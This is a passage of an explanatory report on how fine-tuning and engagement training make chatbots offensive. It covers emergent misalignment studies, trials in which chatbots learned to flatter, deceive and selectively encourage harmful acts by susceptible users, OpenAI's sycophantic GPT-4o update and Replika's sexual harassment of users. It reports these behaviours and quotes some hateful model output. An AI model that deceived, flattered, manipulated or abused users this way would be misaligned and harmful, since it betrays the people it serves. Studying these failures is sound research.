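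Some researchers dispute that the model acquires a villain's character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model loses its learned restraints and reverts towards the base model. In one test, the unmodified GPT-4o rated the insecure-code model's replies as far more likely than its own to have been written by a human. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, similarly describes narrow training as eroding safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also gets worse at keeping its characters distinct, so its replies become erratic whichever character it is playing.

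Wang and colleagues found evidence that the erosion of safety training is not the whole explanation. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had little safety training to lose. However, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant as well as strengthening villainous ones, so a model may both lose some of its safety training and take on a villain's character. In a product, a model that had reverted towards its base would mostly be abusive in conversations that were already abusive, whereas one with a villain's character would also be hateful to polite users.

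### How far further training reverses the change

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect in GPT-4o, which they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, by training it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after the retraining.

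Bad behaviour can also persist in situations that the usual tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. It then passed the standard test almost perfectly. But when they added a system prompt about coding, like those in the insecure-code training data, it again gave a substantial share of bad answers to two of the eight questions. A company that trained a chatbot on hostile social media threads and then corrected it might likewise see good behaviour in its tests, but bad behaviour when the chatbot next entered a hostile thread.

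### Training for swearing and crude humour

Insecure code is very different from what makers of provocative chatbots want. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment closer to their aims, by the pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which first wrote factual answers about topics from Wikipedia. Another model then added swearing without changing the facts. Two models checked the results and rejected any that insulted the reader or disparaged an ethnic group. About 2,000 answers remained for fine-tuning.

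The fine-tuned model swore constantly and was less coherent. On the questions from the original study, an automated judge rated many of its answers as badly misaligned, but megasilverfist read the 75 with the worst scores and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were merely selfish. In one answer with the lowest possible score, the model swore at a bored user and then asked sensible questions about what was boring them. The judge had penalised swearing despite being instructed to ignore it. Automated tests of a foul-mouthed chatbot could therefore exaggerate how far its values have changed.

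They had changed a little, though. Megasilverfist found no malicious answers from the comparison model, which had learned from the same kind of text without the swearing. Asked for one wish, the profane model demanded the whereabouts of a woman who had left, and described her in degrading sexual terms. It also insulted users, although the two checkers had tried to keep such insults out of its training data. Megasilverfist thinks the model had taken on the character of someone who swears a lot, and that such people are often rude and occasionally nasty but don't want to enslave humanity. In a follow-up, megasilverfist found that the internal changes in several misaligned models fell into distinct groups, so swearing and insecure code may not bring out the same bad character.

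Megasilverfist also noticed that ordinary models, without any fine-tuning, sometimes gave misaligned answers when told very directly to swear. This resembles what happened with Grok in March 2026, when users asked for vulgar posts and Grok included false accusations against the dead.

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned a model on crude but harmless answers about excrement. This also produced some emergent misalignment, while comparable answers without the crudeness did not have the same effect. Another experiment listed in that work, by Anders Woodruff, produced misalignment by training only on aesthetic preferences. Perhaps any training that takes a model far from its usual manner also disturbs its values somewhat.

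### Training for a political slant

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used even milder training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. The answers, written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's checks on training data. They trained other versions of the model on 100 answers recommending country music, or on 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of a human resources consultant who sees individual problems as structural ones.

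The models' stated opinions shifted on subjects the training never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale where 1 spans an issue from one end to the other, training on the right-leaning economics answers moved the model 0.186 to the right on average, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Training on the workplace advice moved it 0.152 to the left with a quarter as many examples.

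Some of the answers were discriminatory. When asked only what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning economics model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. A more conversational version said genetics explained 70–80% of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. Another, trained on practical business questions, said the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, had "hit a nerve". The left-leaning economics model defended political violence.

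Graham and colleagues also asked each model 85 leading questions about hard-right views and rated how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, the right-leaning economics model 0.28 and the country-music model 0.65. On a matching set about hard-left views, the original scored 0.11 and the right-leaning economics model 0.31. The economics model thus gave more extreme answers than the original on both sets, which looks like a loss of restraint as well as a change of politics.

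They then tried to produce the same changes by putting five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt, as samples of how it should answer. On economics, this had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning. On other subjects, it usually moved the model in the same direction but much less, and it rarely produced the extreme answers. Examples of insecure code in the prompt did not cause broad misalignment either. A company that wants a chatbot with a slant takes a smaller risk if it writes the slant into the instructions, and it can also use prompts to preview some of the side effects of fine-tuning.

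The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the right-leaning answers moved opinions by only 0.04 and the left-leaning ones by 0.09. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers half and half with ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted in only 2 of 10 subject areas, while the left-leaning model remained so in all 10.

### Which groups the models target

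The only count of hateful answers by target group comes from AE Studio, an AI company. Its researchers Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt published the results in a June 2025 Wall Street Journal opinion piece, which MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, which took twenty minutes and cost $10. Then they asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about what future it would like for various groups of people. The original GPT-4o described good futures for all of them.

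The fine-tuned model was extremely hostile to Jews more often than to any other group, and nearly five times as often as it was negative about Black people. It wrote, for instance, that it wanted a world in which Jews had been "eradicated". Answers about Arabs were hostile 10% of the time and answers about Muslims 7%. The figure was under 5% for Hispanic people, Black people, Buddhists and Christians. Questions about white people produced the most worrying answers overall, but some of these were white-supremacist fantasies rather than hatred of white people.

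Berg and Rosenblatt did not give the exact rate for Jews, although their other figures imply that it was below 25%. Their article also doesn't explain how they decided that an answer was hostile, and the result comes from one model with one kind of fine-tuning. But it fits Grok's worst posts in July 2025, which were about Jews. None of the fine-tuning examples mentioned Jews or any other group. However, antisemitism has a long written tradition of conspiracy theories and slogans, and a character that a model pieced together from the villains and extremists in its training text would probably share it.

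### Replications and failures

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned, though the Gemma models much less than the others. A Llama model with one billion parameters gave up to 9% bad answers. One critic was unimpressed by the paper because the cleanest replication of the original experiment with Qwen had produced only about 5% bad answers. Turner and colleagues got their stronger results from new training data.

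The effect doesn't seem to depend on what a model reads about AI in its initial training. *Alignment Pretraining* took four models that had seen different amounts of text about AI, including one that had seen extra stories of well-behaved AI, and fine-tuned them on each of three sets of bad examples. Every model became misaligned with every set.

By contrast, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and it was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

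These studies used different training data and different tests, so their rates are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied one procedure to eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data. They used 3,202 test items, where most earlier studies had used between eight and about fifty, and scored abuse and discrimination separately. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that fine-tuning fills up:

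shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model was abusive in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards, the shift would be 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. The table gives averages over the training sets.

| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination | All eight kinds of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
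| Qwen3 8B | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.173 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.162 | 0.224 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.191 | 0.170 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The effect of the training varied greatly between models, and a model's size did not predict it. Training on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible. The two newest models were the least affected, but one of them, Qwen3.8, may owe its result partly to an unusual design. Fine-tuning reached every layer of that model, but in 48 of the 64 layers it did not alter the part that combines information from different tokens. Ministral's scores on tests of ability also fell by nearly seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each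 set, and a second run might give somewhat different numbers.

Averaged over these models, training on insecure code produced no bad answers to the eight questions from the original study, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. Tests using these questions can therefore miss the harm as well as exaggerate it. A company that relied on them to test a fine-tuned chatbot could conclude that nothing was wrong when the chatbot had begun to treat groups unequally.

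### How much this explains about real products

A company that trains a chatbot to be rude may also cause other bad behaviour that it didn't expect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 sets of ordinary-looking training data that cause unexpected bad behaviour, such as recommending self-harm. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of these sets predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. An AI model was correct 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues searched for such data deliberately, so their collection can't show how often a company would create it by accident. But they cite a real case in which data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the company found out only after release.

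Fine-tuning on even ordinary data can make a model more abusive. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. When they sent it requests that a chatbot should refuse, it threatened to kill the user for voting and made a sexual insult. The original model had done nothing like this. Because the requests invited abuse, the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning weakened the model's restraint than that it made the model hateful.

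The known failures of real products, however, have had simpler causes. Tay repeated its users' words, and Lee Luda retrieved sentences from private chats. xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 posts on three lines of instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault. No company has publicly traced hateful output in a consumer product to emergent misalignment.

The experiments also used a much higher proportion of bad data than a company is likely to use. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in varying proportions, and misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature rose measurably at 5%, before the tests showed any change. In the swearing experiment, which was the closest to deliberate rudeness, the model's tone changed far more than its values.

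Emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause of any incident so far, but it could plausibly have contributed at xAI. Musk had publicly asked for "politically incorrect" statements to train Grok on, and Graham and colleagues got antisemitic and racist answers from models trained on much milder material. If xAI used those statements, they could have made Grok more likely to respond to a bad instruction with hatred of Jews in particular. The company could check this by measuring persona features in the versions of Grok from before and after 4 July 2025, but it does not seem to have published such measurements.

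If training did contribute, deleting the old instructions did not remove the whole fault. A company that retrains a model to correct it should test the model in the kind of conversation that the bad examples came from, because Dubiński and colleagues found the remaining problems there. Training on scores can also produce the fault. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, by giving high scores to bad advice, without showing it any examples. It too became misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes said it had a "bad boy" persona. A company that trains on user approval also relies on scores, which it cannot inspect for hateful content as it could a set of examples.

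## Experiments in which chatbots were trained for engagement

Engagement tuning means adjusting a chatbot, by training or by instructions, so that people use it more or react to it more. xAI used instructions when it told Grok to "keep it engaging". A company can instead train a chatbot by rewarding replies that hold people's attention. Users' behaviour determines the scores, so nobody has to describe an engaging reply. The model may learn to produce insults or flattery, depending on what users respond to.

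### How engagement becomes a score

A chatbot's records contain signs of user interest, such as how long each conversation lasted, whether the user came back the next day and which replies got a like. The developer picks one of these signs and labels each past reply 1 if the sign followed it and 0 if not. A reward model learns to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it, and can then score replies that no user has seen. Some researchers replace real users with a second language model, which simulates an audience that rates replies or votes on them.

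The reweighting formula, in which each point of score multiplies a reply's probability by a fixed factor, can be used to estimate the effect of such a score. In the earlier example, 2% of the base model's replies were abusive and scored 3 points lower than the rest, and training reduced them to about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the company adds an engagement score, and abusive replies gain 2 points on it because angry users write back. Abusive replies now score only 1 point lower than the rest, so their weight is 0.02 × exp(−1), or about 0.0074, while the other replies keep their weight of 0.98. Abusive replies then make up 0.0074/0.9874 of the total, or about 1 in 130.

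If abuse puts users off, the same arithmetic makes it rarer:

| Effect of abuse on the engagement score | Total gap in score | Abusive replies |
|---|---|---|
| No engagement score | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loses 2 points | −5 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Gains 2 points | −1 | 1 in 130 |
| Gains 4 points | +1 | 1 in 19 |

Developers also decide how much each score counts. Suppose the engagement score gets half the weight and abuse doesn't affect it. The quality score then counts for half as much as before, so the gap falls from 3 points to 1.5 and abusive replies rise to about 1 in 220. Adding an engagement score can therefore make abuse more common even if users don't reward it, because it reduces the weight of the quality score, which penalizes abuse.

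### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained its chatbots for engagement and tested them on live users. The work is dated because it used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that is far weaker than current models.

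The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had produced bland replies. They then trained small reward models on users' chat logs. One predicted whether the conversation would continue after a reply, another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one that scored highest.

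Over thirty days, the reward model for continuing conversations made them 23.6% longer on average than they were with no reward model, and 12.1% more users were still active on the thirtieth day. The reward model for replies that users left alone made conversations only 3.6% longer, but 24.7% more users were still active. With a reward model that predicted both, 30.3% more users were still active.

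Irvine and colleagues report no measure of offensive or discriminatory output, or of any other harm. Their labels could have rewarded abuse, because a user who sends two angry messages after an insult counts as having continued the conversation. But the retention figures suggest that replies that prolong a conversation don't always bring people back, and replies that users rejected seem to have hurt Chai more than dull ones did. The results with star ratings also suggest this. A reward model trained to avoid replies with one or two stars, out of four, lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to pick out four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2%.

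Choosing among four candidates also limits how far a reward model can change a chatbot. Training the chatbot itself on the scores avoids this limit. If 2% of candidates are abusive and the reward model always scores them highest, the chatbot gives an abusive reply whenever at least one of the four is abusive, which happens 7.8% of the time. With sixteen candidates, which Chai also tried, this rises to 28%.

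### Bad advice for the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot itself, mainly using Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by a language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

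In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling, theft or violence. Some were susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to replies encouraging the temptation, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them from notes about their character, and encouraged them while advising everyone else properly. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. A trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and explained how to avoid being noticed.

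In another version, the notes gave users' favourite colours instead of describing anyone as gullible. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour to tell them apart. When there were no notes and both kinds of user began with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of these conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

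The same thing could happen with abuse. Suppose 2% of users give abusive replies 2 extra points and everyone else takes 2 points off. A model that can tell the two groups apart will abuse the first in about 1 in 130 replies and the second in about 1 in 7,300. Its overall rate will be about 1 in 3,500, well below the 1 in 1,000 it had without the engagement score. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that engagement training had made its chatbot less abusive, even though the 2% were getting about half of the abuse.

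But Williams and colleagues did not find more abuse. When they ran the trained models on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of unfinished web sentences, the toxicity scores barely changed. The harms they measured were bad advice, lies about failed bookings and excessive agreement. Because the toxicity test used general web text, it could have missed abuse that appeared only with certain users, just as it missed the bad advice.

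The researchers' closest result to discriminatory output concerns politics. Simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right, a far-right movement, asked the chatbot about contested issues, and it learned to agree strongly with whatever they thought, however extreme. The researchers did not count racist statements, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone will also agree with racists, and it can do so politely.

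The remedies only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, even as 75% of the data, did little to stop the bad advice but improved the models' scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings, but the booking chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

All of these users were simulated, and some situations were contrived; the booking tool, for example, always failed. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. The lack of realism matters less than it might seem, though, because the behaviour can emerge even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

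### Competing for a simulated audience

Chatbots also write for audiences, as Grok does on X. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news article. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose one. The sample biographies include those of fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

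In the more successful of two methods, the model trained on each winning message and also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested it on 1,024 new items for each task. Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The models' instructions told them to stay faithful to the facts. GPT-4o checked the messages for bad behaviour, with these results:

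| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Speeches with populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Speeches with figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage harmful acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

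El and Zou report many of these changes as relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is a change from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's 39.8% rise in harmful encouragement is a change from about 10 posts to 14. Their test for disinformation checks only whether a message contains a figure that is not in its source. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

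Llama became more popular while adding fewer invented figures to its posts, so gaining popularity doesn't always require falsehood. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex and income. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased again, by average relative increases of 19% and 18%. The rate of invented figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly.

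Real people judged only the sales messages. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated shoppers to predict what real ones like. It is weaker evidence about social media, where people can reply to a false post and point out the error.

El and Zou didn't test for insults, slurs or hostility to a group. Their populism test comes closest, since it checked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one speech, the model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" before training, and after training it wrote of opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The audience had rewarded the model for naming an enemy, but a political party is a normal target in a campaign, and the experiment doesn't show that training for votes would have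 made the models attack an ethnic or religious group.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the failure, OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. This is the mechanism in the worked example, where a new score takes weight away from an old one, but here the new score also favoured sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately,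 so the ratings were probably not the only cause.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT to release. The company tested several candidates on some of its users, who preferred one known internally as HH. Four employees said that people using HH were also more likely to come back every day, which had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and the company's release process had no test for sycophancy.

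OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's staff concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged on X that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering.

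The GPT-4o update is the best evidence from a widely used product that training on approval can change a chatbot's character, though in this case the chatbot became more flattering. OpenAI listed validating doubts, "fueling anger" and reinforcing negative emotions among the model's faults, but did not report more insults or slurs. A chatbot that encourages a user's anger at an ex-wife or an immigrant neighbour may also disparage them. OpenAI did not publish examples or say how often the anger was directed at a group.

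### Whether abuse drives users away

These four cases provide little evidence about offensive speech. Only Williams and colleagues tested for abusive language, and they found almost no change. As of 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that counted a chatbot's insults and slurs to real users before and after training it for engagement.

One might expect training for engagement to reduce abuse, since people tend to avoid those who insult them. Meta has the best evidence for this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on this score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts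 received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers took the training too far, the model added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

New users whose first-day reactions to replies included a larger share of hearts were also more likely to be active in their second week. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active then, and the same difference in the share of thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and a user may dislike a reply for many reasons besides rudeness, but they suggest that a company that trained its chatbot to insult ordinary users would lose some of them.

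But Meta's reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the safety score to compensate. The two scores tended to conflict, and both versions trained for hearts did somewhat worse on safety than the ordinary one. The paper doesn't separate hateful replies from other unsafe ones, but its results suggest a plausible route from engagement to offensive output, in which a user asks for a racist joke, dislikes being refused, and so teaches the chatbot to comply.

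Users also differ in how much rudeness they tolerate. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) studied reactions to chatbots that give feedback in different styles. Some participants called the challenging chatbot "snarky", "crass" or "rude", and one was startled by its "aggression". Others found it playful, and one said it came across as a comedy routine that they couldn't take seriously. A reward model trained on the average user would probably learn to penalize that tone, but one that could identify playful users might learn to reward it for them.

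The argument that abuse drives people away is weaker for public posts than for private chats, where the person who reads an insult is usually its target. The target of a public post may be someone else, and readers who enjoy the attack can like and share it. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of political abuse on X, cites earlier research in which posts about the opposing side drew roughly four times as much engagement as posts about one's own. That figure covers all posts about opponents, not just abusive ones, and includes angry replies as well as approving ones.

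The effect may depend on the platform. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) classified 620,045 posts from fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women). Toxic posts tended to get more engagement on Reddit but less on the Chinese network Weibo. The paper suggests that censorship and stronger norms against public conflict explain the Weibo result. If so, training for engagement could make a chatbot hostile on one network and polite on another.

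*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a network whose users are language models. Accounts that posted toxic messages got slightly more engagement than the others. But 80% of these accounts did a little better with their non-toxic posts, so toxicity probably wasn't what made them popular. The remaining 20% got far more engagement when they were toxic. A company that copied the most successful accounts could pick some from that 20% and wrongly conclude that toxicity raises engagement for most accounts. The results also may not apply to people, whose tastes may differ from those of language models.

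Training text selected for engagement can also affect a model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers gave models further training on posts from X, without using a reward model. Models trained on short posts that had been very popular displayed "dark personality traits". This result describes the character the models displayed, not how often they insulted users.

An experiment on engagement and abuse would also need a comparison model trained for another purpose, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more toxic, as *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) also found.

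### Which users stay

Users who leave a chatbot stop giving feedback, so a company that keeps retraining it learns more and more from those who like it as it is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of users enjoy a hostile chatbot and 90% of them stay each month, while only 70% of the others do. After six months with no new users, the share who enjoy hostility would grow from 5% to about 19%. The share would also grow with other numbers, as long as users who enjoy hostility are more likely to stay. Abuse can therefore get better ratings in each new round even if it drives most users away.

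Some users look for hostility. One of the most popular characters on Zeta, the Korean role-play app, is a school bully, and some people who tag Grok on X ask for vulgar replies. The newsletter Big Technology reports that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from around 500,000 in late December 2025 to nearly a million in early January 2026, and that 82% of its weekly users over six months were male, compared with 49.9% for ChatGPT. Grok's notoriety evidently didn't prevent the growth, and its sexualised features may have helped. But the newsletter has no figures on why people stayed, and Claude's audience was also 77.8% male, although Claude isn't marketed as provocative.

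*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a social media experiment in which a change to users' feeds led them to share fewer toxic posts. More of the drop came from users looking at fewer posts altogether than from their becoming less inclined to share toxic ones. The change had a similar effect on harmless "good morning" posts, so users may lose interest when a feed no longer suits their tastes, whatever those are. This makes it hard to tell whether toxicity in particular had kept users on the platform. A company that wants to keep users who like hateful posts has the same reason to show them such posts as to show greetings to users who like those.

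Some users also wanted ChatGPT's flattery to continue. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o when it released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because so many people protested. Fortune (2026) reported that when the company was retiring the model again in February 2026, "thousands of messages" about it filled the chat during a live interview with Altman. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

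## Companion chatbots: Replika, Bad Rudi and Meta's internal rules

In July 2025, xAI introduced Bad Rudi, a cartoon red panda that insults whoever talks to it, for people who enjoy a hostile chatbot. Many users of Replika, an older companion app, wanted a friend and complained that it made sexual advances instead. Senior staff at Meta had approved written standards that allowed the company's chatbots to demean people for their race. Comparing these products helps separate offensive output that is a fault from offensive output that somebody has reasonably chosen.

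### Replika

Luka released the Replika app in November 2017 and markets it as "a companion who cares". By October 2024 it had more than ten million registered users. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied its Google Play reviews. They collected 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and dropped 51,730 that were too short to give context or long enough to be expensive to process. They then used sentiment-detection software to select the negative reviews, which left 35,105.

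Two people labelled a sample of 500 reviews according to whether the writer complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot, and they agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, label the same 500. GPT-4 matched the human labels slightly better, but GPT-3.5 was cheaper, so the researchers used it to label all 35,105 reviews. It flagged 1,040, and people read those and kept 800.

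| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, without enough detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Advances that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or commands that failed to stop it | 85 | 10.6% |
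| Advances very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |

A review could count in more than one row. One user had chosen the "brother" setting specifically to avoid advances and got them anyway. Another, who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting, complained that the chatbot assaulted them in role-play. Several reviewers wrote that the chatbot claimed to be watching them through their cameras, which the researchers think it made up. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after it threatened to chase them.

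In 21 of the 800 reviews, the writers said they were minors. One, who was in elementary school, complained that the chatbot had flirted with them and said they were a couple. Google Play reviews don't show the writer's age, so the true number of minors may be higher.

Nobody can tell from the reviews how often Replika harassed people. The 800 make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and about 0.5% of all those collected, but neither figure is a share of users or of messages. Most users never write a review, and unhappy ones are probably more likely to. A single review may describe one message or several months of them. Some complaints are also missing, because the researchers removed the longer reviews and, apart from the sample of 500, nobody checked the ones that GPT-3.5 didn't flag. Measuring the rate would require data from the conversations.

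In September 2022, Luka let Replika's avatars send selfies, though at first only female avatars could send erotic ones. Complaints of harassment rose, peaking at just under 3% of reviews in December, when male avatars could send erotic selfies too. The peak came shortly before the press took up the story, so publicity doesn't explain it. Italy's data protection authority then barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply.

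Training may also have contributed. By August 2021, Replika ran on Luka's own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If those users rewarded sexual replies, the model could have learned to make advances to everyone. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots learned to give harmful replies only to the users who liked them, but Replika apparently did not distinguish between users in this way. Nobody outside Luka seems to have tested this explanation.

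These users did not want the advances, but Luka may not have seen them as a fault. The app blurred many of the unwanted photos and then offered a subscription to see them. One reviewer's chatbot offered lingerie pictures at the seventh message, saying it "missed" the reviewer. Even if the language model started flirting by accident, someone had to build the paywall for the photos. In the summer of 2024, Replika was still running paid advertisements that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

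Luka's position is known mainly from secondhand accounts. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, the company promoted Replika as a romantic or sexual partner and later denied that it had intended to. Luka does not seem to have replied to their study.

### Bad Rudi

xAI had advertised rudeness before. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the company's description of Grok's "Unhinged Mode", whose answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". Bad Rudi appeared on 14 July, six days after Grok's posts praising Hitler, together with a flirtatious anime character called Ani. Both ran on Grok 4, according to a TIME article republished by Inbox.lv.

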